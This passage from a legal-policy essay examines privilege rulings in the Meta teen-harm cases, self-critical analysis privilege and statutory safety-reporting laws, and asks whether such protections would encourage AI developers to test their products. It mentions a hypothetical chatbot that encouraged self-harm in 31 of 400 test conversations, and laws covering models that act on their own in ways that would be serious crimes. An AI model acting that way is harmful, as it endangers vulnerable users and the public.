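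Williams read the documents privately and ruled on 23 October 2025. Her *Order Granting the District's Opposed Motion for an Order Finding No Privilege*, issued in the Superior Court of the District of Columbia, rejected the District's argument that Meta had waived the privilege. In October 2021 a senior Meta executive had publicly denied that the company commissions research and then brushes it "under the carpet". Williams held that such a statement does not waive the privilege unless it discloses specific legal advice. A company can therefore publicly claim to be open without waiving privilege over its lawyers' contrary advice.

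She ruled for the District on a different ground, the crime-fraud exception, which removes the privilege when a client uses legal advice to further a crime or fraud. In the 1990s, a Minnesota judge used the exception to release tobacco companies' papers. In the District, the exception also covers other misconduct that is "fundamentally inconsistent with the basic premises of the adversary system".

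The District had to show probable cause, meaning enough evidence for a reasonable and prudent person to believe that Meta had used its lawyers' advice to further such misconduct. It did not have to prove that Meta had done anything wrong. Williams noted that the lawyers had told researchers to "remove", "block" and "limit" their work after the federal lawsuits over teenagers' mental health had begun. She found probable cause that Meta had sought and followed this advice to "obfuscate" its liability, but added in a footnote that she had not decided whether it had done so.

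Meta called the messages "routine, appropriate lawyer-client discussions" and said nobody had deleted or destroyed any findings, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Loses Bid to Block Internal Docs on Teen Mental Health* (2025). Meta asked Williams to reconsider, but she refused in January 2026, saying the company could not use "sleight of hand" to describe the messages as something else, as Curley (2026) reports in *Meta Can't Revisit Order Blocking Clawback Of Attorney Docs*. She also gave a new reason, that the messages were "direct evidence" of consumer fraud.

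Meta then sought a writ of mandamus, an exceptional order requiring a lower court to correct a ruling before the case is over. The District's appeals court denied the petition on 16 July 2026. According to MLex's *DC Court of Appeals denies Meta petition to keep documents confidential* (2026), the court applied a standard under which Meta could win only if the record "clearly and indisputably foreclosed" the conclusion that it had used legal advice to further a fraud. Under that standard, the court could have doubted Williams's reasoning and still denied the petition. Mandamus does sometimes succeed in such disputes. In 2021 another appeals court granted it in a case involving Boeing and rejected a broad reading of the exception, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *In re The Boeing Co* (2021).

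### Why other judges disagreed

The plaintiffs in the federal litigation against Meta asked for the same four documents. In January 2026, Magistrate Judge Peter Kang refused to apply the crime-fraud exception, as Field (2026) reports in *No Crime-Fraud Exception For Meta Docs In Discovery Row*. Kang agreed that a lawyer's advice to destroy evidence could lose the privilege. But Meta had kept the versions of its research from before and after the lawyers' advice, so no evidence had disappeared.

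In *An Attorney-Client Communication Advising Spoliation is Not Privileged*, Berman (2026) goes through Kang's reasoning document by document. Two documents were about changing a study proposal, but the researchers said Meta did not make the change. In another, the lawyers had discussed redesigning the study. The slides for executives did change. Kang ordered Meta to produce the earlier versions so the plaintiffs could see every edit without reading the advice behind it. If those versions did not exist, the plaintiffs could ask him to apply the exception after all.

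The two judges also applied different law. In Kang's court, the plaintiffs had to show that, more likely than not, Meta was committing or planning a crime or fraud when it sought the advice, and the advice furthered it. That is harder than showing probable cause. And Kang considered sworn statements from Meta's employees that Williams had declined to look at.

A California state court in Los Angeles sided with Meta three days after Kang did. It held that the privilege covers a lawyer's advice on what research a company should do next, how to describe it and whether to publish it, as long as nobody destroys the evidence or conceals it in litigation. Daily Journal's *Judge rejects bid to pierce Meta privilege claims in social media MDL* (2026) reports that in May, Kang again refused to apply the exception when a group of states asked about advice on a slide deck, but ordered Meta to produce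 the original deck.

The US Chamber of Commerce and NetChoice, a trade association of online companies, argued in their *Brief Amici Curiae of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States* (2026) that the District of Columbia order threatens ordinary legal advice. Lawyers routinely warn employees not to present a guess as the company's conclusion or write "this is negligence" in their notes. Such advice makes a company's liability harder to prove, so it might count as obfuscation under Williams's reasoning. The groups added that companies are routinely accused of fraud, and that the reasoning in Williams's January ruling would remove the privilege whenever an opponent made such an accusation. LCJ's *Misapplying the Crime-Fraud Exception Threatens the Attorney-Client Privilege* summarises a similar brief.

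The groups are right that "obfuscate" is too vague a test, but their examples are less convincing as a defence of what Meta's lawyers reportedly did. A lawyer is well placed to correct an engineer who writes "this is negligence", because that is an amateur legal opinion. But when a researcher finds that teenagers are vulnerable, she is reporting on the subject she was hired to study, and a lawyer knows no more about it than she does. The judges who ruled for Meta said only that the plaintiffs could get the research without seeing the lawyers' advice, and did not say that the lawyers had behaved well.

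### The chat that reached the jury

The plaintiffs eventually got some of the advice too, without needing the crime-fraud exception. At the August 2026 trial in Oakland, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers had to decide whether Jason Sattizahn, the former Meta researcher, could testify that lawyers had pushed him to change his findings. Daily Journal's *Meta judge draws line between legal, business advice in privilege fight* (2026) reports her view that a lawyer's comments on research in progress are business advice, which the privilege does not protect. She planned to consider each communication separately, and she protected one exhibit that was entirely a lawyer's legal opinion.

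She also explained how a jury could learn about a change to a report even when the legal advice behind it was privileged. If a lawyer told a researcher to revise report A and the company published it as A1, the researcher could still describe what was in A. A lawyer's edits may therefore give plaintiffs two versions to compare and let them invite the jury to guess why the report changed.

On 25 August, Gonzalez Rogers overruled Kang and let the states see the full text of a chat dated 7 July 2023. Its date and subject match the last of the four documents in the District of Columbia case. Members of Instagram's well-being team were preparing slides for Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, and at least six lawyers were editing the slides. MLex (2026) quotes one employee's guess that the lawyers "don't want a paper trail". The same employee later passed on a lawyer's instruction to get the slides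 "buttoned up" so they created no litigation risk for Mosseri or another executive.

Mosseri testified that he had never encouraged people to bring him less information, and that legal review helped executives make better decisions. Francesco Fogu, who led product design on the team, said that data removed from the start of the presentation appeared later in it, and that the meeting led to new protections for teenagers. If Fogu is right, the lawyers' edits did less harm than the chat suggests. Jurors saw the lawyers' instructions, which were meant to protect executives from litigation.

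Meta settled with the states the next day. Gonzalez Rogers approved the deal after a hearing where she raised concerns about how the company was handling privilege, according to Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*.

### What an AI developer could shield

Courts have started to apply these rules to AI developers. In the copyright litigation against OpenAI, a judge rejected most of the company's claims that its messages about training data were legal advice. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, authors sued over the data that Meta used to train its AI and alleged that the company shared pirated books with others while downloading them. In February 2025, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2025) ordered Meta to submit documents for private review because the judge thought that the crime-fraud exception could apply.

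Magistrate Judge Thomas Hixson later reviewed one of Meta's internal documents entry by entry in a *Discovery Order* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025). He let Meta withhold the entries its lawyers had written but ordered it to disclose those written by an employee who was not a lawyer. The employee had changed the document's status to "LEGAL_REVIEW", but Hixson ruled that he was only carrying out a compliance policy. Hixson refused to apply the crime-fraud exception because Meta had created the document after the alleged file-sharing ended, and advice cannot further a crime that is already over. On that reasoning, the exception is less likely to apply when a developer's lawyers investigate a past injury than when they help prepare a risky launch.

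The rulings suggest roughly what a developer's evaluation team could keep from a plaintiff:

| Record | Could the developer withhold it? |
|---|---|
| Safety tests that it runs before every launch | Rarely, even if a lawyer supervises them |
| Notes by compliance staff who are not lawyers | Rarely |
| An engineer's question to a lawyer about a test result | Usually, but not the result itself |
| A lawyer's memo on whether the result creates a duty to warn users | Usually |
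| Tests that lawyers commission to defend a suit over an injury | Usually, unless the developer relies on them in court |
| A lawyer's comments on research in progress | Perhaps in a California state court, but probably not before Gonzalez Rogers |
| Drafts from before the lawyer's comments | Rarely |

Most of the suits over ChatGPT are in a state court in San Francisco, where attorney-client privilege can protect more than it does in federal court. California's courts look at the dominant purpose of the relationship between lawyer and client, while federal courts look at the primary purpose of each communication. A developer's lawyers might therefore keep a comment on a test report out of the San Francisco cases but have to disclose it in a federal one. Evidence from one case can end up in another, so a cautious lawyer would plan for the less protective court.

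Suppose, though, that a developer could rely on the privilege. It still might not test more. In the $100m example, a company that knows of a hazard and leaves it alone expects to pay $140m if the jury sees the record and $30m if it does not, while fixing the hazard costs $45m in all. If the company has an 80% chance of keeping the record out, leaving the hazard alone costs

(0.8 × $30m) + (0.2 × $140m) = $52m

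so the company pays for the fix. Once the chance rises above about 86%, leaving the hazard alone becomes cheaper. With a privilege that never failed, the expected cost of testing would be $1m + 0.2 × $30m, or $7m, which is still more than the $6m cost of not testing. In this example, then, even a perfect privilege would not persuade the company to test, and the uncertainty that the business groups complain about is what makes a company that knows of a hazard fix it.

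The privilege may best protect a company that decides not to test at all. Kang relied on Meta having kept its earlier drafts, but a study never started on a lawyer's advice has no drafts to compare. Under the Los Angeles ruling, advice about the direction of future research is privileged as long as nobody destroys or conceals evidence, and cancelling a study before it starts does neither. The jury could still hear that the developer never ran the test, but not that its lawyers had advised against it.

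## Legal protection for a company's honest self-criticism

Attorney-client privilege protects a company's communications with its lawyers, so it rarely covers an engineer's frank report to the managers who could fix a problem. A proposed rule, the self-critical analysis privilege, would let a company withhold candid evaluations of its own failings, on the theory that people criticise their work more honestly if nobody can quote them in court. Most US courts refuse to recognise the privilege or confine it to narrow fields. Congress and state legislatures have been more willing to protect such evaluations, and researchers have checked whether some of the older laws lead organisations to examine themselves more.

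### From a hospital to a cruise ship

Frank Bredice died at Doctors Hospital in Washington in December 1966. In the malpractice suit that followed, the plaintiff asked for the minutes of staff committee meetings on his death. A national accreditation body expected hospitals to hold such meetings at least monthly to review deaths, infections and errors in diagnosis, and the doctors understood that what they said was confidential. In *Bredice v. Doctors Hospital, Inc.* (1970), the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia denied the request. The judge thought that doctors would stop criticising each other's work if their remarks could be used in a malpractice case. A plaintiff could still obtain the minutes by showing exceptional necessity, and the protection depended on the meetings reviewing completed treatment rather than being part of a patient's current care.

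Other courts took up the idea. In 1971 a federal court in Georgia protected a defence contractor's confidential assessment of its equal-opportunity practices, and Environmental Law Reporter (1995) lists later rulings on accounting records, securities and academic reviews. The privilege appeals to companies because it lets a business assess its compliance "without creating evidence that may be used against them", in the words of a 2001 ruling quoted in Adams and Reese's *Scope of privilege for environmental compliance audits*.

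The leading case on safety reviews concerns Kevin Dowling, first mate of the cruise ship *Independence*, who slipped on deck in December 1988 and badly injured his back. He blamed oil from a leaking roller chock, a device that stops mooring lines from rubbing against the ship. The shipping company gave him heavily redacted excerpts from the minutes of four meetings of the ship's safety committee and withheld the rest, claiming that they were protected as self-critical analysis. Two of the ship's officers made the same claim when they refused to say who had known what about the leak. A jury then found that the company had not been negligent.

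The federal appeals court for the western states ordered a new trial. The Ninth Circuit's *Dowling v. American Hawaii Cruises, Inc* (1992) set out the test that other courts have since borrowed. A company that claims the privilege must show that:

- the information comes from its own critical analysis of itself
- the public has a strong interest in the free flow of that type of information
- the flow would shrink if opponents could obtain the information
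- it prepared the document expecting to keep it confidential, and did so

The court left open whether the privilege exists, but held that even if it does, it cannot cover voluntary, routine safety reviews done before an accident. The judges thought companies have good reasons to carry out such reviews even without the privilege, such as avoiding lawsuits and a bad reputation. They noted that car makers kept testing after the Pinto verdict. They added that an injured person needs to know whether the company considered a hazard dangerous and whether it sent anyone to repair it. If manufacturers could withhold safety reviews, plaintiffs could rarely prove the malice that punitive damages require.

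The Ninth Circuit was more sympathetic to investigations of accidents that have already happened. It did not disagree with a 1987 ruling that protected the opinions and recommendations in a railway's accident report, since people are more likely to hold back when they expect a lawsuit. On this reasoning, an AI developer might be able to protect its inquiry into a user's death, but not the tests it ran before launch.

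The judges had little evidence, beyond the car makers' behaviour and advertisements, that companies would keep looking for hazards. They were probably right about roller chocks, which are cheap to repair, but the $100m example shows why they may be wrong when the repair is expensive.

### Why the Supreme Court's reasoning counts against the privilege

Two years before Dowling won his new trial, the Supreme Court rejected a very similar request. After the University of Pennsylvania denied Rosalie Tung tenure, she complained of discrimination. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces the employment discrimination laws, demanded the confidential reviews by other academics. The university replied that reviewers would be less candid if they knew outsiders might read their comments.

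In *University of Pennsylvania v. EEOC* (1990), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously refused to create a privilege for universities' peer-review files, though it was willing to assume that confidentiality helps peer review. Courts interpret privileges strictly because the public is entitled to everyone's evidence, and the justices thought that weighing candour against that entitlement was mainly a job for legislatures. They added that if a "smoking gun" existed, it would probably be in the peer-review files. They also saw no way to limit the privilege to universities, since law firms, publishers and musicians could make the same argument.

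The same reasoning applies to a company's safety reviews. The case for protecting them rests on the same prediction about candour, and they are just as likely to contain the best evidence. A developer could answer that Congress had given the EEOC a statutory right to relevant evidence, and had considered confidentiality without adding a privilege. No such statute governs a family's suit over a chatbot. But the U.S. Supreme Court's warnings about the strict interpretation of privileges and the lack of a natural limit to such a privilege did not depend on that statute.

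Many lower courts have read the decision broadly. In *Lund v. City of Rockford* (2017), a federal magistrate judge in Illinois called it "the deathblow" to the self-critical analysis privilege. The city's police had written a report on a man's complaint about his arrest. The city handed over the facts in the report but blacked out most of the investigator's analysis, and the judge ordered it to produce the whole report.

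Courts still occasionally recognize the self-critical analysis privilege. In *Block Island Fishing Inc* (2018), a federal court in Massachusetts protected a company's review of a collision. Foley & Lardner's *Can the Self-Critical Analysis Privilege Protect Sensitive Company Product Evaluations?* cites a trial judge in the Midwest who presumed that the privilege exists, although the appeals court over that judge has refused to adopt it. Few lawyers would rely on such rulings. McGuireWoods' *New York City's "Peer Review" Privilege and Alligators in the Sewers* (2026) compares any broad version of the privilege to the urban myth in its title. It describes a March 2026 ruling against New York City, which had tried to withhold a report on the suicide of a man in custody.

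When an injury claim rests on state law, state law also decides what is privileged, even in federal court. Most of the suits over ChatGPT are in California, where only the legislature can create a privilege. In *Cloud v. Superior Court* (1996), a California appeals court rejected the self-critical analysis privilege for that reason.

### Protections written into statute

Medicine has the most protection. *Peer-Review Protections within Hospital Credentialing and Privileging* reports that all 50 states and the District of Columbia have peer review laws, most of which combine confidentiality with some immunity from lawsuits. In New Jersey, for example, regulations that took effect in 2008 protect a document only if the hospital prepared it "exclusively" as part of an approved process of self-critical analysis, according to a summary from New Jersey Courts. The law firm McGivney and Kluger reports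 that the state's supreme court held in *Brugaletta v. Garcia* (2018) that the process and its results are protected unconditionally if the hospital follows the required procedures.

Four other models show how differently lawmakers have struck the bargain.

| Law | What it protects | What stays open | What it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act (2005) | Analyses that a hospital prepares for an outside safety organisation | Medical charts, bills and other original records | A report to the organisation, but no repair |
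| Self-test privilege in fair-lending law (1996) | Results of voluntary tests that create new facts | Loan files, and the test's existence, scope and method | Corrective action if the test shows a probable violation |
| Voluntary safety reporting in aviation | Staff from most penalties, and reports from release by the regulator | The airline's own copies, in some lawsuits | A prompt report and, in airline programmes, any recommended correction |
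| State environmental-audit laws | Audit reports, penalties for disclosed violations, or both | Monitoring data that the law requires, and facts from other sources | Usually prompt correction, plus disclosure to escape penalties |

Congress passed the Patient Safety Act after the Institute of Medicine estimated in 1999 that medical errors killed at least 44,000 Americans in hospital each year. Suppose a nurse gives a patient ten times the right dose. The hospital works out why and sends its analysis to a patient safety organisation, a federally listed body that compares reports from many hospitals. The patient's lawyers generally cannot obtain the analysis in state or federal court, but they can still obtain the patient's chart, which shows the dose. The hospital keeps this protection even if it makes no changes in response to the analysis.

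A hospital cannot use the Act to hide records that other laws require it to create. Florida's supreme court applied that limit in 2017, when it let patients see medical-error reports required by state law. With a similar limit in AI law, the privilege would cover fewer records as governments required more tests. The Ninth Circuit, by contrast, thought that fairness gave a company a stronger claim to protection if the government had forced it to criticise itself than if it had volunteered.

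The fair-lending privilege is the closest model for testing an AI system. Congress had human testers in mind, such as a black and a white customer with matching finances who each ask a bank for a loan. The bank can withhold the results from regulators and applicants who accuse it of breaking the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. But if the test shows that a violation probably occurred, the bank must look for the cause and take appropriate steps to correct the violation. It loses the privilege if it publishes the results or uses them in its defence.

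The test must also produce information that the bank could not get from its loan files. A bank would probably qualify for protection if it ran its credit model on 10,000 invented pairs of applicants, with each pair identical except for signs of their sex. An analysis of 10,000 past decisions for sex bias probably wouldn't qualify, even though the data is more realistic, because the results come from existing files.

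Aviation programmes mainly protect the person who reports. Since 1976 pilots and others have reported their mistakes to a system that NASA runs for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a fine or suspension, though not after a crime or an accident. Many airlines also have programmes in which a committee of company, union and FAA representatives reviews employees' reports and recommends corrections.

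A federal statute restricts what the FAA can release from these programmes, but judges have disagreed about whether airlines must hand over the reports in lawsuits. After an American Airlines jet crashed near Cali, Colombia, in 1995, a Florida judge recognised a limited privilege for pilots' reports. After a Comair jet crashed in Kentucky in 2006, another judge ordered the airline to hand its reports over, because Congress had restricted only the agency. Airline employees kept reporting despite this uncertainty, perhaps because they worry more about their licences than about their employer's legal bills.

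Oregon passed the first environmental audit privilege in 1993, and about half the states adopted some kind of protection. A privilege lets a company withhold its audit report from opponents. Immunity reduces or removes the penalty for a violation that the company finds, discloses and corrects. Some states offer both, and a company usually loses them if it acts in bad faith or fails to correct the problem. The federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) opposed the privileges and offered lower penalties instead. Under its Audit Policy, a company that finds a violation through a systematic audit can avoid the punitive part of the fine if it meets several conditions, which normally include reporting the violation within 21 days and correcting it within 60.

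### Whether protected companies look harder

The state environmental laws offer the best test because researchers could compare states with and without them. The National Conference of State Legislatures did this for manufacturing plants in 1998 and found no sign that the laws led to more auditing. Companies had other reasons to audit. In a 1995 Price Waterhouse survey, more than 90% of the companies that audited said one reason was to find and correct violations before government inspectors did.

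Lower penalties seem to bring more disclosures. By October 1999, about 670 organisations had used the EPA's policy to disclose actual or possible violations at more than 2,700 facilities. "Coerced Confessions" (2008), by Jodi Short and Michael Toffel, found that a facility was more likely to disclose a violation if regulators had recently taken enforcement action against it, and also if it had immunity for what it disclosed. Since the facilities with most to fear from inspectors were readier to disclose, legal protection alone may not produce candour.

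"Big Field, Small Potatoes" (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2004) compared violations that companies disclosed under the EPA's self-audit policy with those found by ordinary enforcement. The typical disclosed violation was relatively minor and more likely to concern paperwork. Companies may have found few serious problems, or they may have kept quiet about the ones they found. Sarah Stafford's 2007 study of hazardous-waste facilities gives some support to the second explanation. Facilities that disclosed violations faced fewer inspections later, so a company could gain by disclosing something minor.

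Toffel and Short reported in 2011 that facilities that disclosed violations and promised to police themselves later improved both their compliance and their environmental performance. In a related 2010 study, they found that companies were more likely to keep such promises when regulators watched them closely, and less likely when they had poor records. But Mary Evans, Lirong Liu and Stafford (2011) found that audits had no significant long-run effect on hazardous-waste violations among manufacturers in Michigan, a state with both privilege and immunity.

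These studies mostly compare companies that chose to audit or disclose with companies that did not, and those that did may have been better run to begin with. The studies also measure violations of written rules, whereas an AI developer often has no rule to compare its results with. Even so, the evidence for immunity combined with inspection is clearly stronger than the evidence for secrecy.

The evidence from medicine and aviation is more favourable but harder to interpret. In 2019 the inspector general of the US health department reported that 59% of general hospitals worked with a patient safety organisation. Of those, 80% said that its feedback had helped prevent future harm, but this is the hospitals' own opinion, with no comparison group. NASA's system, which also protects those who report, has received more than two million reports. But a pilot who reports a near miss wants to avoid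 a suspension and may have little to lose if the airline has to change a procedure, whereas an AI company that reports on its own chatbot may have to give up revenue.

### What victims lose

Critics object that these laws hide facts from injured people. Supporters reply that the laws protect only the analysis, and that anyone can still find out what happened. That reply works fairly well for hospitals, because the chart exists whether or not anybody reviews the case, and the patient's expert can read it and reach an independent view.

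Protecting a company's comments but not the underlying facts works less well for AI, because a test can create the facts. The engineer in the chatbot story created one by finding that the product encouraged self-harm in 31 of 400 scripted conversations. Protecting that number would deprive the family of the best evidence that the company knew, but protecting only the engineer's comments would still leave the company with a reason to avoid the test. Fair-lending law resolves this conflict by protecting the new facts but requiring the company to fix the problems they reveal, which is more honest than pretending that plaintiffs can still get the facts.

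Even if a judge let the family repeat the test, the result would show only that the product was dangerous, not that anyone at the company knew. This would weaken claims for punitive damages most, as the Ninth Circuit warned.

Secrecy can also mislead the public when a company advertises that it has examined itself. The German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* describes the civil rights audit that Facebook commissioned in 2018. The auditors' public report, released in 2020, strongly criticised the company, but Facebook had no obligation to follow their advice. Outsiders could still read the report and complain. If a privilege had let Facebook withhold it, the company could have taken credit for the audit while keeping the criticism secret.

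### What protection does to the company's sum

Suppose the company in the $100m example gets a privilege that never fails and has no conditions. Its chance of having to pay returns to 0.3, so leaving a known hazard alone costs $30m and fixing it costs $43m, the same as when the managers heard of the hazard only in conversation. The company therefore leaves the hazard alone, and the test is worth nothing to the company. Even a perfect attorney-client privilege would not persuade it to test.

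Such a privilege could do harm if the company was going to test anyway, perhaps because its customers insisted. The company would leave in place a hazard that it would have fixed without the privilege, and society's expected cost would rise from $11m to $21m, slightly more than if nobody had tested.

Suppose the privilege lasts only if the company repairs the hazard, as in fair-lending law. Leaving the hazard alone costs $140m again, because the jury sees the record. Repairing it costs $43m, so the company repairs it. But the expected cost of testing is $1m + 0.2 × $43m, or $9.6m, and the company still prefers not to test. Even complete immunity for companies that repair what they find would reduce that cost only to $1m + 0.2 × $40m, or $9m.

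| Protection | Cost of leaving a known hazard | Cost of fixing it | What the company does if it finds it | Expected cost of testing | Expected cost of not testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $140m | $45m | Fixes it | $10m | $6m |
| Unconditional privilege | $30m | $43m | Leaves it | $7m | $6m |
| Privilege if it repairs | $140m | $43m | Fixes it | $9.6m | $6m |
| Immunity if it repairs | $140m | $40m | Fixes it | $9m | $6m |

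Conditional protection has so little effect because most of the company's cost is the repair, which no privilege makes cheaper. It changes the company's decision about testing only when that decision is already close. Without protection, the company stops testing if a fix would cost more than $20m. A conditional privilege raises that limit to $22m, and conditional immunity raises it to $25m.

If the fix costs $21m, though, the conditional privilege is well worth having, because the company starts to test and society's expected cost falls from $20m to $7.2m. People injured by the remaining hazard would find it harder to win compensation, but far fewer people would be injured.

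The example also leaves out the quality of the work. If a company could protect a written report by acting on it, the company would have less reason to let its lawyers discourage writing one, as lawyers often did after data breaches. This may be the best argument for a conditional privilege, although the environmental studies did not test it.

### Proposals for AI, and what a workable rule would need

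*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) warns that a review may help establish negligence if it shows that a developer was aware of a possible harm and didn't respond appropriately, and that legal worries can lead employees to censor themselves. But no prominent proposal from 2025 or 2026 seems to give developers a privilege over their own safety tests in injury suits. Most would protect other parties, or protect developers from other kinds of legal risk.

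*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) has the most detailed discussion. It recommends safe harbours for outside auditors and good-faith researchers, meaning rules that shield them from legal action if they meet set conditions. Without these, an auditor might turn down the riskiest systems for fear of being sued by a developer whose share price fell after a bad report. The protection would depend on responsible disclosure and would not be blanket immunity. Developers could offer much of it by contract without waiting for a new law.

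Brundage and colleagues are much warier of protecting developers. They think the case for a liability shield is strongest when a user knowingly misuses a model in a way that even the best precautions could not have stopped. They say companies would get "something for nothing" if they received a broad shield in return for a shallow audit.

Other proposals offer developers more:

- California's SB 813 would have set up voluntary testing by outside panels, with legal protection for companies that took part. It stalled in 2025, and Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025) reported that its backer, the nonprofit Fathom, planned a new version with a different kind of protection.
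- Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, suggest that a cap on liability, like the one for nuclear power, could encourage developers to document their safety work thoroughly. This is almost the reverse of a privilege, because the company would be paid to create records.
- An amendment that a Republican congressman offered in June 2026 would let companies share information about severe AI risks without breaking antitrust law. Latta (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*, would also exempt some notices to the government from public-records requests, but would not stop a plaintiff from seeking a company's own files.

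The Great American AI Act, a draft bill from the same month, would require outside audits of large developers twice a year. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) lists reports to a federal official and whistleblower protection among the bill's terms, but mentions no privilege for the auditors' findings.

Texas law goes furthest. Under a statute that took effect in January 2026, a developer has a defence against the state's penalties if it discovers its own violation through testing, including attempts by its staff to make the AI system misbehave. The defence resembles the immunity in environmental law, but it applies only when the attorney general enforces that statute, so an injured user can still ask for the test results in an ordinary lawsuit.

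A privilege for AI evaluations would have to depend on the company fixing the problems its tests find, or it would remove the main reason to fix them. Deciding what counts as a repair would be difficult because, while a factory's permit limits its discharge, nobody has set a limit on how often chatbots may encourage self-harm. If a filter cut the failures from 31 in 400 to 3, the company would say it had fixed the problem, and the family of the next victim would disagree. Somebody independent would need to repeat the test and judge the result against a standard the company did not write. The company would also have to complete the repair by a deadline or restrict the product.

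The privilege should cover only tests beyond those already required by law or standard in the industry. Otherwise developers could keep secret the results of tests they would have run anyway. They should have to keep the raw logs and the tested version of the model so that an injured person's expert could repeat the test. Regulators should see the full results. The privilege should end if the company cites the test in its defence or tells the public something that the results contradict, since New Mexico's case against Meta depended on that kind of contradiction.

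A rule like this might persuade developers to look for problems that are fairly cheap to fix, and to record what they find. It would not be enough for the $40m fix in the example, because the company would still save $3m by not testing, even if it never had to pay a victim anything after making the repair.

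## Required records, required testing and penalties for not looking

A conditional privilege still leaves a company free not to test, and in the $100m example the company uses that freedom. Lawmakers can instead make ignorance more expensive, or forbid it. Suppose courts treated a failure to test as negligence in itself, and this raised the company's chance of having to pay without a record from 0.3 to 0.7. Not testing would then cost

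0.2 × 0.7 × $100m = $14m

Testing still costs $10m, so the company tests, as it would at any chance above 0.5. A law requiring the test would not depend on what juries think. It would raise the company's expected cost by $4m and cut society's by $9m.

### Records a developer has to keep

The EU's AI Act gives developers less choice about what to write down. Since August 2025, companies that put a new general-purpose model on the European market have had to document their main design choices and the reasons for them, how they tested the model, and what they designed it to optimise for. This requirement applies to opaque models as well as readable ones, so a developer cannot lawfully leave the model's objective out of its files. It could still describe the objective so vaguely ("helpful and safe replies") that a jury would learn nothing from the description.

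Developers of the most powerful models have further duties. As Kierans and colleagues explain, the Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities, and so poses a "systemic risk", if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The developer must test such a model, including by trying to provoke bad behaviour. It must also reduce the risks it finds and report serious incidents. The European Commission's AI Office can demand the documents. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15m, whichever is higher.

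Separate rules apply to "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. These systems must log events automatically, and the provider must keep the logs for at least six months. The provider must also keep technical documents, including signed and dated test reports, for ten years. National authorities can ask to see these records. The rules were due to start in August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed that year to postpone them until 2 December 2027, and until 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other safety laws already cover. A companion chatbot would not usually count as high-risk, so its maker would mostly face the duties on general-purpose models. Those duties would apply only if the maker had built the model itself.

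American law has no general equivalent. The federal courts' main rule on lost electronic evidence, Rule 37(e), applies only if a party should have kept data for a lawsuit, failed to take reasonable steps to keep it, and cannot restore or replace it. If the loss harms the other side, the judge can order whatever is needed to repair that harm, such as letting the jury hear about the deletion. The harshest penalties, which include deciding the case against the party that lost the data, require the same proof of intent that the publishers suing OpenAI would need.

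Penalties for destroying evidence can matter at trial. Google let employees' chats be deleted automatically after 24 hours while Epic Games was suing it over its app store. At the 2023 trial, Judge James Donato told jurors they could infer that the missing chats would have hurt Google, and the jury found for Epic. California's state courts use a similar instruction when a party has intentionally concealed or destroyed evidence.

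But Rule 37(e) applies only to records that once existed. In the chatbot story, it would punish the company for deleting the engineer's report after the family's lawyer wrote, but not for cancelling the 400 conversations in February. Because the rule makes existing records harder to get rid of, it may even give companies more reason not to create them.

### When missing evidence counts against the maker

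The EU's new Product Liability Directive goes further. It expressly treats software as a product and applies, through laws each member state must pass, to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Liability is strict, but an injured person must still prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the injury, which can include medically recognised psychological harm.

Suppose the family in the chatbot story lived in France. They would first have to give the court enough facts and evidence to make their claim plausible, and the chat log would probably be enough. The court could then order the company to disclose relevant evidence it holds, as far as necessary and proportionate, while protecting trade secrets. This is a large change for most of continental Europe.

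The court would presume that the chatbot was defective if the company failed to hand over the evidence, if the harm came from an obvious malfunction, or if the chatbot did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of harm. The directive's preamble gives the example of a product that lacks legally required logging. A provider of high-risk AI that ignores the AI Act's logging rule could therefore face both a fine and a presumption that its product is defective.

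Not all of these presumptions apply to a company that chose not to look for problems. A court can order the company to disclose only evidence it has, which excludes the results of a test nobody ran. The family would then have to rely on another provision, under which the court must presume a defect if technical complexity makes the claim excessively difficult to prove even after disclosure and the claimant shows that a defect is likely. The court can presume causation in the same way. The company can rebut any of these presumptions, but it would want test results to do so.

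Ignorance is also a poor defence under the directive. A maker can usually escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect when it sold the product, but the court judges this by the most advanced knowledge available anywhere, not by what the maker knew. Because the directive provides for compensation rather than punitive damages, a record that the company knew of a danger increases the damages less than it would in California. Both features should make testing more attractive in Europe, though no court has yet applied the new rules to a chatbot.

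The directive does not cover every claim. According to Kierans and colleagues, the EU abandoned a companion proposal on AI liability in early 2025. Negligence claims against developers in the EU therefore still depend on national law.

### Duties to assess and publish

CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* reports signs of a consensus that frontier developers should have to adopt and publish safety frameworks. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers with more than $500m in annual revenue to publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments and disclose the extent of outside evaluators' involvement.

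The state's Office of Emergency Services receives summaries of the risks from models a developer uses internally. It also receives reports of critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. Developers can black out trade secrets and security details in what they publish, but they must explain why and keep the full text for five years. The attorney general can seek up to $1m per violation.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and is broadly similar. Developers will have 72 hours to report an incident, and a new office in the state's financial regulator will oversee them. Penalties reach $1m for a first violation and $3m for later ones.

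Neither law lets an injured person sue for a violation, but both could help one who sues for something else. A jury could hold a company to the standard in its own published framework. In many states, breaking a safety law also counts as evidence of negligence, or even as negligence itself, if the law was meant to prevent the kind of injury that happened. That rule would cover few cases here, because SB 53 is concerned with incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1bn of damage. A company that never tested its chatbot on depressed teenagers would probably not have broken it. Ramakrishnan notes that, besides human misuse, both states' definitions include a model that acts on its own in ways that would be serious crimes if a person did the same.

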